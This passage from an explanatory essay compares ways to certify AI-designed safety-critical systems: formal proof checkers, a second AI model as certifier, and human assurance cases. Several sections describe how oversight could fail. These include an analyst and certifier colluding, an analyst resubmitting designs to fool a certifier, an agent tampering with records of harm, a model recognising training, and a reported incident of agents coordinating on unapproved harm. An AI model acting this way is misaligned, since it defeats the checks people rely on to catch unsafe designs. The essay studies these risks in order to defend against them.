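2. A fixed program parses the proposal and works out the exact conditions that it has to meet. From then on, the language model cannot change them.
3. The program tests the conditions at up to 5,000 sample points. If one fails, the program rejects the proposal and returns the failing points to the model.
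4. For most of the remaining checks, automated solvers search for a counterexample. If a solver establishes that none exists, the condition holds. If it finds one, the model has to make a new proposal.
5. If the solvers cannot settle a condition or are unsuitable for it, the language model writes a proof in Lean. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and the program rejects any that contains placeholders or unapproved assumptions.
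6. When a proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It can make up to five proposals in 40 minutes for each system.

The program does not rely on the language model's judgement about whether a condition is true or false. A report that a condition is false must include an exact counterexample, which the program then recalculates. Cao and colleagues also proved in Lean that the conditions imply safety, so that step does not depend on a textbook argument that somebody might have copied wrongly.

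In one of their examples, a point moves in a plane according to

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

where a prime marks a rate of change. The point starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The controls, u₀ and u₁, must stay between −1 and 1.

The program could not parse the language model's first answer, because the model had written "B =" in front of the formula. The second was

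B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

This B is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The solvers confirmed three conditions within their time limit, all of which are also easy to check by hand. The controls never exceed ½ in size. In the starting region, B is at least 0.64. The closest point of the forbidden disc is about 1.83 from the origin, so B is below −2.3 throughout that disc.

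The last condition is that B rises everywhere on the circle. Two of the four solvers could not handle the cosine, one needed a bounded region and the fourth ran out of time after 30 seconds. The problem therefore went to Lean. From the equations, the rate of change of B is

B′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. In the third term, the bracket has absolute value at most 1.4 and x₁x₂ has absolute value at most ½, so the term is at least −0.7. The fourth term is never negative. So B′ is at least 0.3, and the point can never leave the circle. The language model's first proof used the right idea but got the name of a theorem wrong. Its second proof applied a theorem incorrectly, and Lean accepted the third.

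Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 systems. The tests covered both safety and stability, and the loop uses a different kind of certificate for stability. Using both the solvers and Lean made a large difference.

| Method | Systems certified, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| One proposal, with no feedback | 63 |
| Solvers only | 57 |
| Lean only | 60 |
| Solvers and Lean, with feedback | 81 |

Detailed feedback also helped. In a separate test on 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, the model repaired only one when told just that the proof was wrong, 17 when given Lean's full error messages, and 21 when given organised messages and suggestions of relevant theorems. Detailed reasons for rejection can help an analyst fool an imperfect certifier, but a sound kernel can provide them without that risk.

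Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier methods on the 51 systems that at least one of those methods could handle. The earlier methods certified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues required the exact conditions. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51. Some of the earlier methods ignored a small region around the point where the system comes to rest, or accepted approximate answers from a solver. Certificates that rely on such shortcuts can prove something slightly different from what their users think.

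LLM2Cert failed on 24 of the 105 systems. Ten runs ended when a request for a Lean proof timed out or the overall time ran out, and six never produced a proposal that the program could parse. The others ended because of invalid Lean output, further timeouts, a limit on requests to the language model or, in one case, the model ending its attempt. None of these failures shows that a system is unsafe, so the owner would still not know whether it is safe. Newer language models would probably do better, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in these tests, with stronger ones.

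The systems were also small. LLM2Cert certified 66 of the 80 taken from earlier literature, but only 15 of the 25 harder ones that Cao and colleagues added, the largest of which had ten variables. None of the 105 systems involves randomness. The results are good evidence that AI can find proofs for compact controllers, but they don't show whether the method would work for something like a power grid controlled by a neural network.

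LLM2Cert does not fully meet the standard of a small proof checker, either. Its 81 certificates rest on 296 conditions. Lean's kernel checked proofs for 43 of these, and for the other 253 the program accepted a solver's verdict. If a solver wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, LLM2Cert would issue a false certificate, and the kernel would not catch the error. The solvers are therefore part of the trusted base, along with the program that works out the conditions. Leaving out the solvers would make the trusted base smaller, but LLM2Cert would certify only 60 systems instead of 81. It would also be slower. On the certificates that each could verify, the solvers took under four seconds on average, while Lean took nearly ten minutes, including the model's time writing proofs.

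### A verifier that asks questions

A certifier can also use an *interactive proof*, in which it questions the prover instead of reading a finished proof. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims they are different colours. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the friend has to guess and will be right half the time.

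The *soundness error* of such a procedure is the highest probability with which any prover, using any strategy, can get the verifier to accept a false claim. In symbols, a soundness error of at most s means that

P(the verifier accepts x) ≤ s for every false claim x and every prover.

One round with the balls has a soundness error of ½, and k rounds reduce it to 2⁻ᵏ. The *completeness error*, the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, is zero here. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. In six families of its tasks, the soundness error is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million.

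At this error rate, an analyst that tries often enough can still get a false claim accepted. After a million independent attempts at 2⁻²³, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 11%. But the verifier can make this chance as small as needed by asking more questions. With 46 rounds instead of 23, the chance over a million attempts falls to about one in 70 million. The prover also can't learn a pattern in the verifier's mistakes, because they depend on fresh random choices. Repeating a question to a human or AI judge who wrongly accepts one design in a thousand doesn't give the same protection, because the judge may repeat the same mistake.

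In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train AI models to act as the prover. They note that accuracy is an average, so a model that is right 99% of the time offers no guarantee about the particular answer a user needs. A "self-proving" model therefore has to prove to a fixed verification algorithm that each answer is correct.

As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a small model to calculate the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For 18 and 48 the answer is 6, and a prover can give a simple proof using the equation 3 × 18 − 48 = 6. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 18 and 48 must also divide 3 × 18 − 48, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger. This check needs no random questions and has a soundness error of zero.

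The model's success rate is an average-case guarantee and the verifier's soundness is a worst-case one, a contrast that gave the later version its title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). The model only has to answer correctly and convince the verifier with high probability on inputs from a given distribution, whereas soundness has to hold against every prover, including one trained to deceive. On unfamiliar inputs, a self-proving model may therefore often fail to convince the verifier, but the verifier still protects the user from accepting a wrong answer.

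The method needs a suitable verifier, which people have to write. That is easy for common divisors, but nobody knows how to do it for a claim such as "this plan will not harm anyone". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory also assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. The same guarantee does not automatically hold when a person or a language model does the checking.

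### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has tried to put this view into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, a lead author of the framework with the three components, was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would also build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs before anyone uses them.

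The plan called for AI that was good at the formal work. ARIA (2025) invited proposals for an £18 million grant to one organisation that would run all the machine-learning research, with strict governance and security. It never awarded the grant. In ARIA's interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the capabilities soon, based on the trend across the last four or five leading models. The agency's chief technology officer responded by suggesting that they stop immediately.

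Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the framework, later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than the original plan expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, for example through more secure software and infrastructure.

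The first reason fits Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon make proofs much easier to find. The second is a setback for their larger ambition, because a proof checker can control powerful AI only if developers have to use it. Without an agreement, a careless or hostile developer can run an AI with no proof. The revised programme can still produce well-verified software and controllers, but it no longer relies on all powerful AI having to pass a proof check.

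The new tools would let many AI agents work on proofs at once. Agents would store their results in a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so every stored theorem would be true if the checker and its axioms were sound. Ammann wants the checker to stay small and trusted, but also to check many proofs in parallel without a single kernel slowing everything down. Running many copies of one small kernel may achieve both, though the software that coordinates them would also need scrutiny. The programme also plans to support certificates in which solvers record their reasoning. A small program could recheck these records, so LLM2Cert would rely much less on its solvers being correct.

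As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects the trusted base to consist increasingly of specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to inspect these, including tools that show them counterexamples, unusual cases and hidden assumptions. This gives AI a role in analysing the claim as well as writing the proof.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal proof has already had some success. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system core that its developers proved correct. In a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs have historically required far more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes AI can change this. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge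 how far it will succeed.

Ammann assumes that AI agents can speed up formal work substantially without anyone having to trust them blindly. But the thesis includes the caveat that the benefit "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and ARIA is still considering whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The concern is reasonable even with a sound proof checker, because the checker can't make an unreliable AI find good proofs, and it can't detect a danger that an AI left out when helping to draft the specification.

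## Second view: the certifier can be a separate AI model

Some researchers would let a second AI model do the certifying, at least where no proof is available, because it can assess things that a proof checker cannot. A proof checker can confirm that the water in the tank stays within 100 litres as long as no reading is more than two steps old. But it cannot use the maintenance log to work out that the gauge keeps sticking, which makes the assumption about readings doubtful. A language model can do this, and can also assess whether a warning label is likely to confuse a tired operator, which nobody knows how to write as a formal specification.

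Such a certifier is not sound, meaning that it will sometimes accept an unsafe design, so its approval is evidence of safety but not a guarantee. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the two models might collude against the people who rely on them, and on how often they make the same unintentional mistakes.

### Checks among systems that nobody trusts

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that the second model does not have to be more trustworthy than the first. He makes this argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urging him to publish the idea around 1990.

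In Drexler's scheme, AI models compete to propose plans, and other models criticise the plans. People choose a plan with the critics' advice, specialised agents carry it out in small steps, and further systems monitor the work. Letting a model certify a design goes further, because in Drexler's scheme people keep the final decision. His central argument is still relevant, because he asks whether people can get trustworthy answers from a group of systems they do not trust individually.

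The obvious danger is collusion. An analyst might leave a weakness in a design for later use, and the certifier might recognise the weakness and approve the design anyway. Drexler argues that collusion gets harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles become more varied and more opposed. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
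|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless every system joins |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible to others |
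| Knowledge of these circumstances | Common to all the systems | Not shared |

According to Drexler, ordinary good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers want competing proposals because they improve answers, and varied critics because they catch bad ones. They limit the connections between components, use fixed models that do not remember earlier tasks, and give each model only the information its task requires.

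Much depends on the condition about defectors. Suppose any one of ten critics can stop a design by pointing out its flaw, and each has an even chance of going along with a deception. All ten go along about once in a thousand times if they decide independently, but half the time if they are copies of one model and always decide alike. Giving every critic a veto also blocks some good designs. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of good designs, again independently, the ten together block about 40% of them.

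One analyst and one certifier form the smallest group that could collude. The repair loop also has them make repeated decisions and lets them exchange messages, both of which Drexler says help collusion. Developers could use a fresh copy of the certifier for each submission and restrict its replies to a short, fixed form, although short replies would slow down honest repairs.

Drexler's argument is informal game theory, and he reports no experiments. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) points to one discouraging incident, the 2026 Hugging Face hack. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Tieman and Markou warn that near-identical agents can fail together. The incident is a reason to take Drexler's conditions seriously, but it does not show that more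 varied agents with less communication would have behaved better.

### A predictor as guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a certifier that would have no reason to collude. His "Scientist AI" estimates how likely statements are to be true, including statements about what would happen if someone took a given action. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it does not choose its outputs to bring about a result. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and ordinary code would block the action if the estimate was too high.

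Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out how such a guardrail could be careful without knowing which theory of the world is right. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all of which fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Bengio and colleagues would follow the most pessimistic member whose theory is still plausible, because a vote may overrule the one member who correctly foresees harm, and always following the most pessimistic member would forbid far too much.

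Their rule uses these terms:

- A *theory*, τ, gives a probability to every possible observation and to harm. The true theory is τ*.
- The *prior*, P(τ), is the theory's plausibility before any data arrive.
- The *posterior*, P(τ given D), is its plausibility after the data D. It is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that τ gave to D.
- H = 1 means that harm occurs, and x is the proposed action together with its circumstances.
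- C is the highest probability of harm that the guardrail allows.
- α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail ignores it.

The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept, and blocks the action if

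max P(H = 1 given x, τ, D) > C.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

In the tank example, suppose the valve closes at 85 litres and three theories remain: readings are at most one step old (posterior 60%), readings are up to two steps old (30%), or the gauge sometimes sticks (10%). Late readings cannot cause an overflow at this threshold, but if the gauge sometimes sticks, the chance of an overflow tonight is 30%. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 3%, so with C at 5%, a guardrail that used the average would let the plant run. With α at 0.04, the cautious guardrail keeps all three theories, estimates the risk at 30% and blocks the action. If the three theories had equal priors, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 3 ×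 0.04, or 88%. With α at 0.2, the guardrail would drop the sticking-gauge theory and let the plant run.

The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. If nobody has thought of sticking gauges, the proof offers no protection against them. But on a long list, each theory has a small prior and α has to be smaller still, so the guardrail takes very unlikely theories into account and blocks nearly everything.

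Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent samples from an unchanging source. After enough data, one can safely rely on the single theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. But the result does not establish how much data is enough, and an AI agent's observations are rarely independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

They tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its payout. The machine explodes if a payout is too large, so seeking high payouts conflicts with safety. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000.

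Across 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average estimate, sometimes a little better or worse. The game clearly shows the trade-off between safety and reward, but gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to a simple average.

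One remaining practical problem is that nobody can calculate exact posteriors for realistic theories of the world. A neural network would have to estimate them, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in that network. The agent might also tamper with the records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" predict the same data, so more data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail would keep both theories, and it could block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counted as harm under the true theory.

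### What LawZero has published since

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, now develops the Scientist AI. Its research overview describes a generator of ideas "held accountable by a neutral estimator", a pairing that resembles an analyst and a certifier. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

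In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor with its own goals, which might hide harm on purpose. To prevent this, they propose training the predictor on data that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. They also propose never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A certifier trained this way would gain nothing from approving a design, which removes the conflict of interest that arises when developers reward approvals.

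Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell by grouping all possible predictors according to how well they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small but have not measured them. They reason that serious harm would need many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large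 ones, and that training does not favour either.

That reasoning applies less well to a certifier of chemical plants, which might need to be wrong only once, than to a predictor that monitors an AI agent for months and would have to mislead people repeatedly. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it cover inputs designed to fool the predictor, which an analyst that keeps resubmitting designs may well produce.

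The paper sets requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, proposes experiments to test the assumptions and reports no results from a working guardrail.

LawZero has published experiments in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use it to recognise that it is in training. If so, a certifier's behaviour in training might be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

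### When both models miss the same flaw

Two models can miss the same flaw even if they never communicate, so limiting communication between them doesn't solve this problem. The case for a separate AI certifier therefore depends heavily on how often both models miss the same flaws.

Let p₁ be the probability that the analyst misses a flaw, and p₂ the probability that the certifier misses it. If the misses are independent, both models miss it with probability p₁p₂. In general,

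P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where r is the correlation between the misses. This follows directly from the definition of correlation for two events. The table shows what happens if each model misses 10% of flaws.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of the analyst's misses that the certifier also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% |
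| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, the certifier catches 90% of all flaws but fewer than half of those the analyst misses. A more capable certifier can compensate for this, because the share of flaws that both models miss can't exceed the share that either one misses. If the certifier misses only 1% of flaws, at most 1% get past both, however similar the models are.

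In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

Kohli converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. By this formula, the nine models count as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an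 expected number of less than one if their errors were independent.

These questions are about language, and people often disagree on the answers, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. The correlation could be higher or lower for flaws in code or machinery. But these models came from different developers, and that was not enough to make their errors independent.

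### Larger comparisons

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared far more models. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

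On Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. This last result is the most worrying for certification, because developers would naturally choose two of the best models.

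The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r measures how often they are wrong together, so using the 60% as r in the formula would be a mistake. A certifier that accepts a flawed design has failed even if its reasons are unrelated to the analyst's mistake.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked some of their correct answers as wrong. A certifier weaker than the analyst may therefore reject good designs as well as accept bad ones.

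Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are right. Goel and colleagues therefore measure

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. The observed agreement takes account of how much probability each model gives to every answer. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Like the 60%, this score is a different quantity from r.

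In one study, nine models judged the written answers of other models without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arose because the similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were lower but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

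Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, AI certifiers will become less independent as models improve. People will also rely on them more, because the remaining flaws will be harder for people to find.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but measurements from 2026 give little sign that the problem has gone away. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran a test like Kohli's with 32 models. By the measure based on right and wrong answers, the 32 models were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 independent votes, no more than Kohli's nine models were.

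Li and colleagues also replaced at most two members of a panel of five or seven models, swapping models ranked among the six most accurate for models ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved its accuracy. The result suggests that, when pairing an analyst with a certifier, a somewhat weaker model that makes different mistakes can be the better choice.

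Using a second copy of the same model as the certifier is probably the worst option. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a test in which six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written each one. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis allowed for some models being lenient judges and some producing errors that are easy to accept.

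### Why more checks may not help

A developer can ask an imperfect certifier several times, or ask several similar models, and accept a design only if every verdict is favourable, but this helps less than they might hope. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Some flaws fool the certifier more often than others. The flawed designs that pass the first check tend to be those with the most deceptive flaws, so the next check is less likely to catch them.

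In Han's example, half of all answers are correct. The certifier accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are correct, if checks were independent | Accepted answers that are correct, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
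| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After ten checks, the true failure rate is about 3,000 times the rate calculated by assuming the checks are independent. If some flaws fool the certifier every time, more checks won't catch them. Suppose half of all designs are flawed and 5% of those contain such a flaw. Then at least 0.025/(0.5 + 0.025), or 4.8%, of the certified designs will be unsafe, however many checks are run.

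Extra checks can even do harm. If the certifier sometimes rejects good designs, and designs with the most deceptive flaws pass more reliably than good ones, adding checks eventually raises the share of unsafe designs among those certified. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but the mathematics applies to any certifier whose mistakes repeat. Han recommends changing the kind of check, for example by using a different model family or an external tool, instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

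Choosing models for their differences reduces errors a little. Tieman and Markou compared the responses of 38 models to ordinary chat prompts. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts shared, beyond similarities in length and mix of characters. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions, but the correlation was weak, averaging −0.22. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen with this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They suspect the gain is small partly because today's models do not differ very much, even across 20 providers.

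### Separate development in practice

Some engineers already want the generator and the checker to have separate origins. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, cars and banking. One of them, an architect of 5G infrastructure, said that AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails "need to be separate". He compared this to the old rule that programmers should not write the tests for their own code, because they would test what they had built instead of what they should have built.

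Bosch and colleagues interpret the principle as requiring the two AI systems to be independently developed, independently trained and architecturally separate. The architect does not mention training in the quotation, and he is the only interviewee who stated the full principle. Two others, who worked on educational technology and financial analytics, described checking one model's output with another model, which is a weaker form of the same idea. The study recorded what experienced people think and do, but did not measure whether separate development reduces shared errors.

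Independent training is also hard to arrange. Two companies may train their models on much of the same public text, and may use one model's output to train another. A customer who buys from both usually cannot find out how much the models have in common. Bosch and colleagues add that this kind of separation is expensive because it needs duplicate models and more complicated infrastructure.

### Testing whether two models are independent enough

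The independence required depends on how much risk people will accept. If each model misses 10% of flaws and a plant's owner can accept both models missing 2% of them, the formula gives a maximum r of 0.11. None of the 36 pairs in Kohli's main test had a correlation that low.

The most direct test checks whether the certifier catches flaws that the analyst missed. Suppose testers have 1,000 designs with known flaws and the analyst misses 100 of them. A certifier with a 10% miss rate would miss about 10 of those 100 if its errors were independent of the analyst's, and about 55 if they were correlated at r = 0.5. That difference is easy to see, but confirming a very low joint miss rate takes much more testing. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 flawed designs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no joint misses.

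The choice of flaws matters as much as the number. Han recommends testing a checker on the generator's own errors, because a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Flaws that people plant for a test may be of a kind that both models handle well. Flaws found only after a design was in use are better evidence, though there may be few of them. The test designs should also resemble those the certifier will judge, and testers have to repeat the measurement whenever a developer replaces either model. A measure like Tieman and Markou's needs no known flaws, so it could help in choosing promising pairs of models, but it is too weakly linked to shared errors to replace the test.

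Such a test measures only ordinary mistakes, so even a low correlation would not rule out certifier errors that an analyst could find by resubmitting designs. Testers would also need to let the analyst try to get flawed designs approved, with as many attempts and as much feedback as it would have in real use, and count how many the certifier accepts.

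## Third view: people should certify, using an assurance case

In the safety-engineering view, an AI model may help search for hazards, and programs may check some of the evidence, but accountable people should decide whether to certify the whole system.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, have applied this view to AI in several recent papers. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they point out that a system's hazards all lie in its surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing where and how people will use it. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aeroplane. Similarly, nobody could certify the tank's controller without knowing which gauge the plant uses and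 who maintains it.

### Where aircraft safety goes wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional process into eight steps:

1. Describe the system's environment, including the people in it.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Carry out a *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm.
4. Write safety requirements.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard.
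6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. Bring everything together in an assurance case.

Engineers often have to repeat steps, because a safeguard can bring hazards of its own. A fire-suppression system, for example, can fail.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure at step 7, even though engineers rely mostly on code reviews, automated analysis and tests, and use very little formal proof. They trace the failures to step 5, and sometimes to the steps before it. For instance, nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

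Bloomfield and Rushby criticise Dalrymple and colleagues' framework on the same basis. Its world model, specification and verifier correspond to steps 1, 4 and 7, but it leaves hazard analysis, validation and the overall case implicit at best, and they consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. The criticism seems fair, though ARIA's newer work on inspecting specifications and hidden assumptions partly addresses it. Aviation's good record at step 7 doesn't mean that verification would be easy for AI, because engineers understand how aircraft software works.

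Aviation requires some independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it, with more required for more critical systems. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that a separate team also verify machine learning systems, using data that the team has specified and collected itself. Several teams could also write the requirements independently, since close agreement would be a good sign. But agreement would not be conclusive, because people with the same training can share blind spots, as AI models can.

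After an aircraft is certified, investigators still look into incidents and accidents, and the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

### From claim to evidence

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system in a particular use. An argument divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the tank, the top claim might be that it will not overflow at this plant in the coming year. Three smaller claims could support it:

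- If no reading is more than two steps old, the level never goes above 100 litres. The evidence is the formal proof for the threshold of 85.
- While the gauge works, no reading is more than two steps old. The evidence is the engineers' measurements.
- If the gauge sticks, an independent switch closes the valve in time. The evidence is the switch's inspection and test records.

A proof checker can settle the first claim, but people have to judge the other two.

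Bloomfield and Rushby call their version Assurance 2.0. It generally requires that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be too. It also separates what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. Suppose no delay exceeded two steps in a month of measurements. To conclude that no delay ever will, the engineers need a further reason, such as a limit imposed by the wiring. Reviewers should also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. A reading that stays steady all night fits a closed valve, but it also fits a stuck gauge, so it is weak evidence for either.

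Reviewers challenge the case with *defeaters*, specific reasons why part of it might be wrong. One reviewer might object that the engineers measured the delays only in summer, and another that the switch shares a power supply with the gauge. The developers have to refute each defeater, change the design or persuade the certifiers to accept the remaining risk. Refuted defeaters can stay on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts somebody has already considered. Reviewers can also write a complete counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these methods because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance.

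An AI analyst could be very useful for finding defeaters, because people can check its objections without trusting it. A counterexample is a particularly strong defeater. A mistaken objection wastes time but does not get an unsafe system approved. Letting an AI write the case for approval is much riskier.

Assurance 2.0 also sets a high standard for finishing a case, requiring that reviewers be unable to think of any new information that would change their judgement. But a case can meet this standard and still overlook a danger that no reviewer has thought of.

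### A systematic search for hazards

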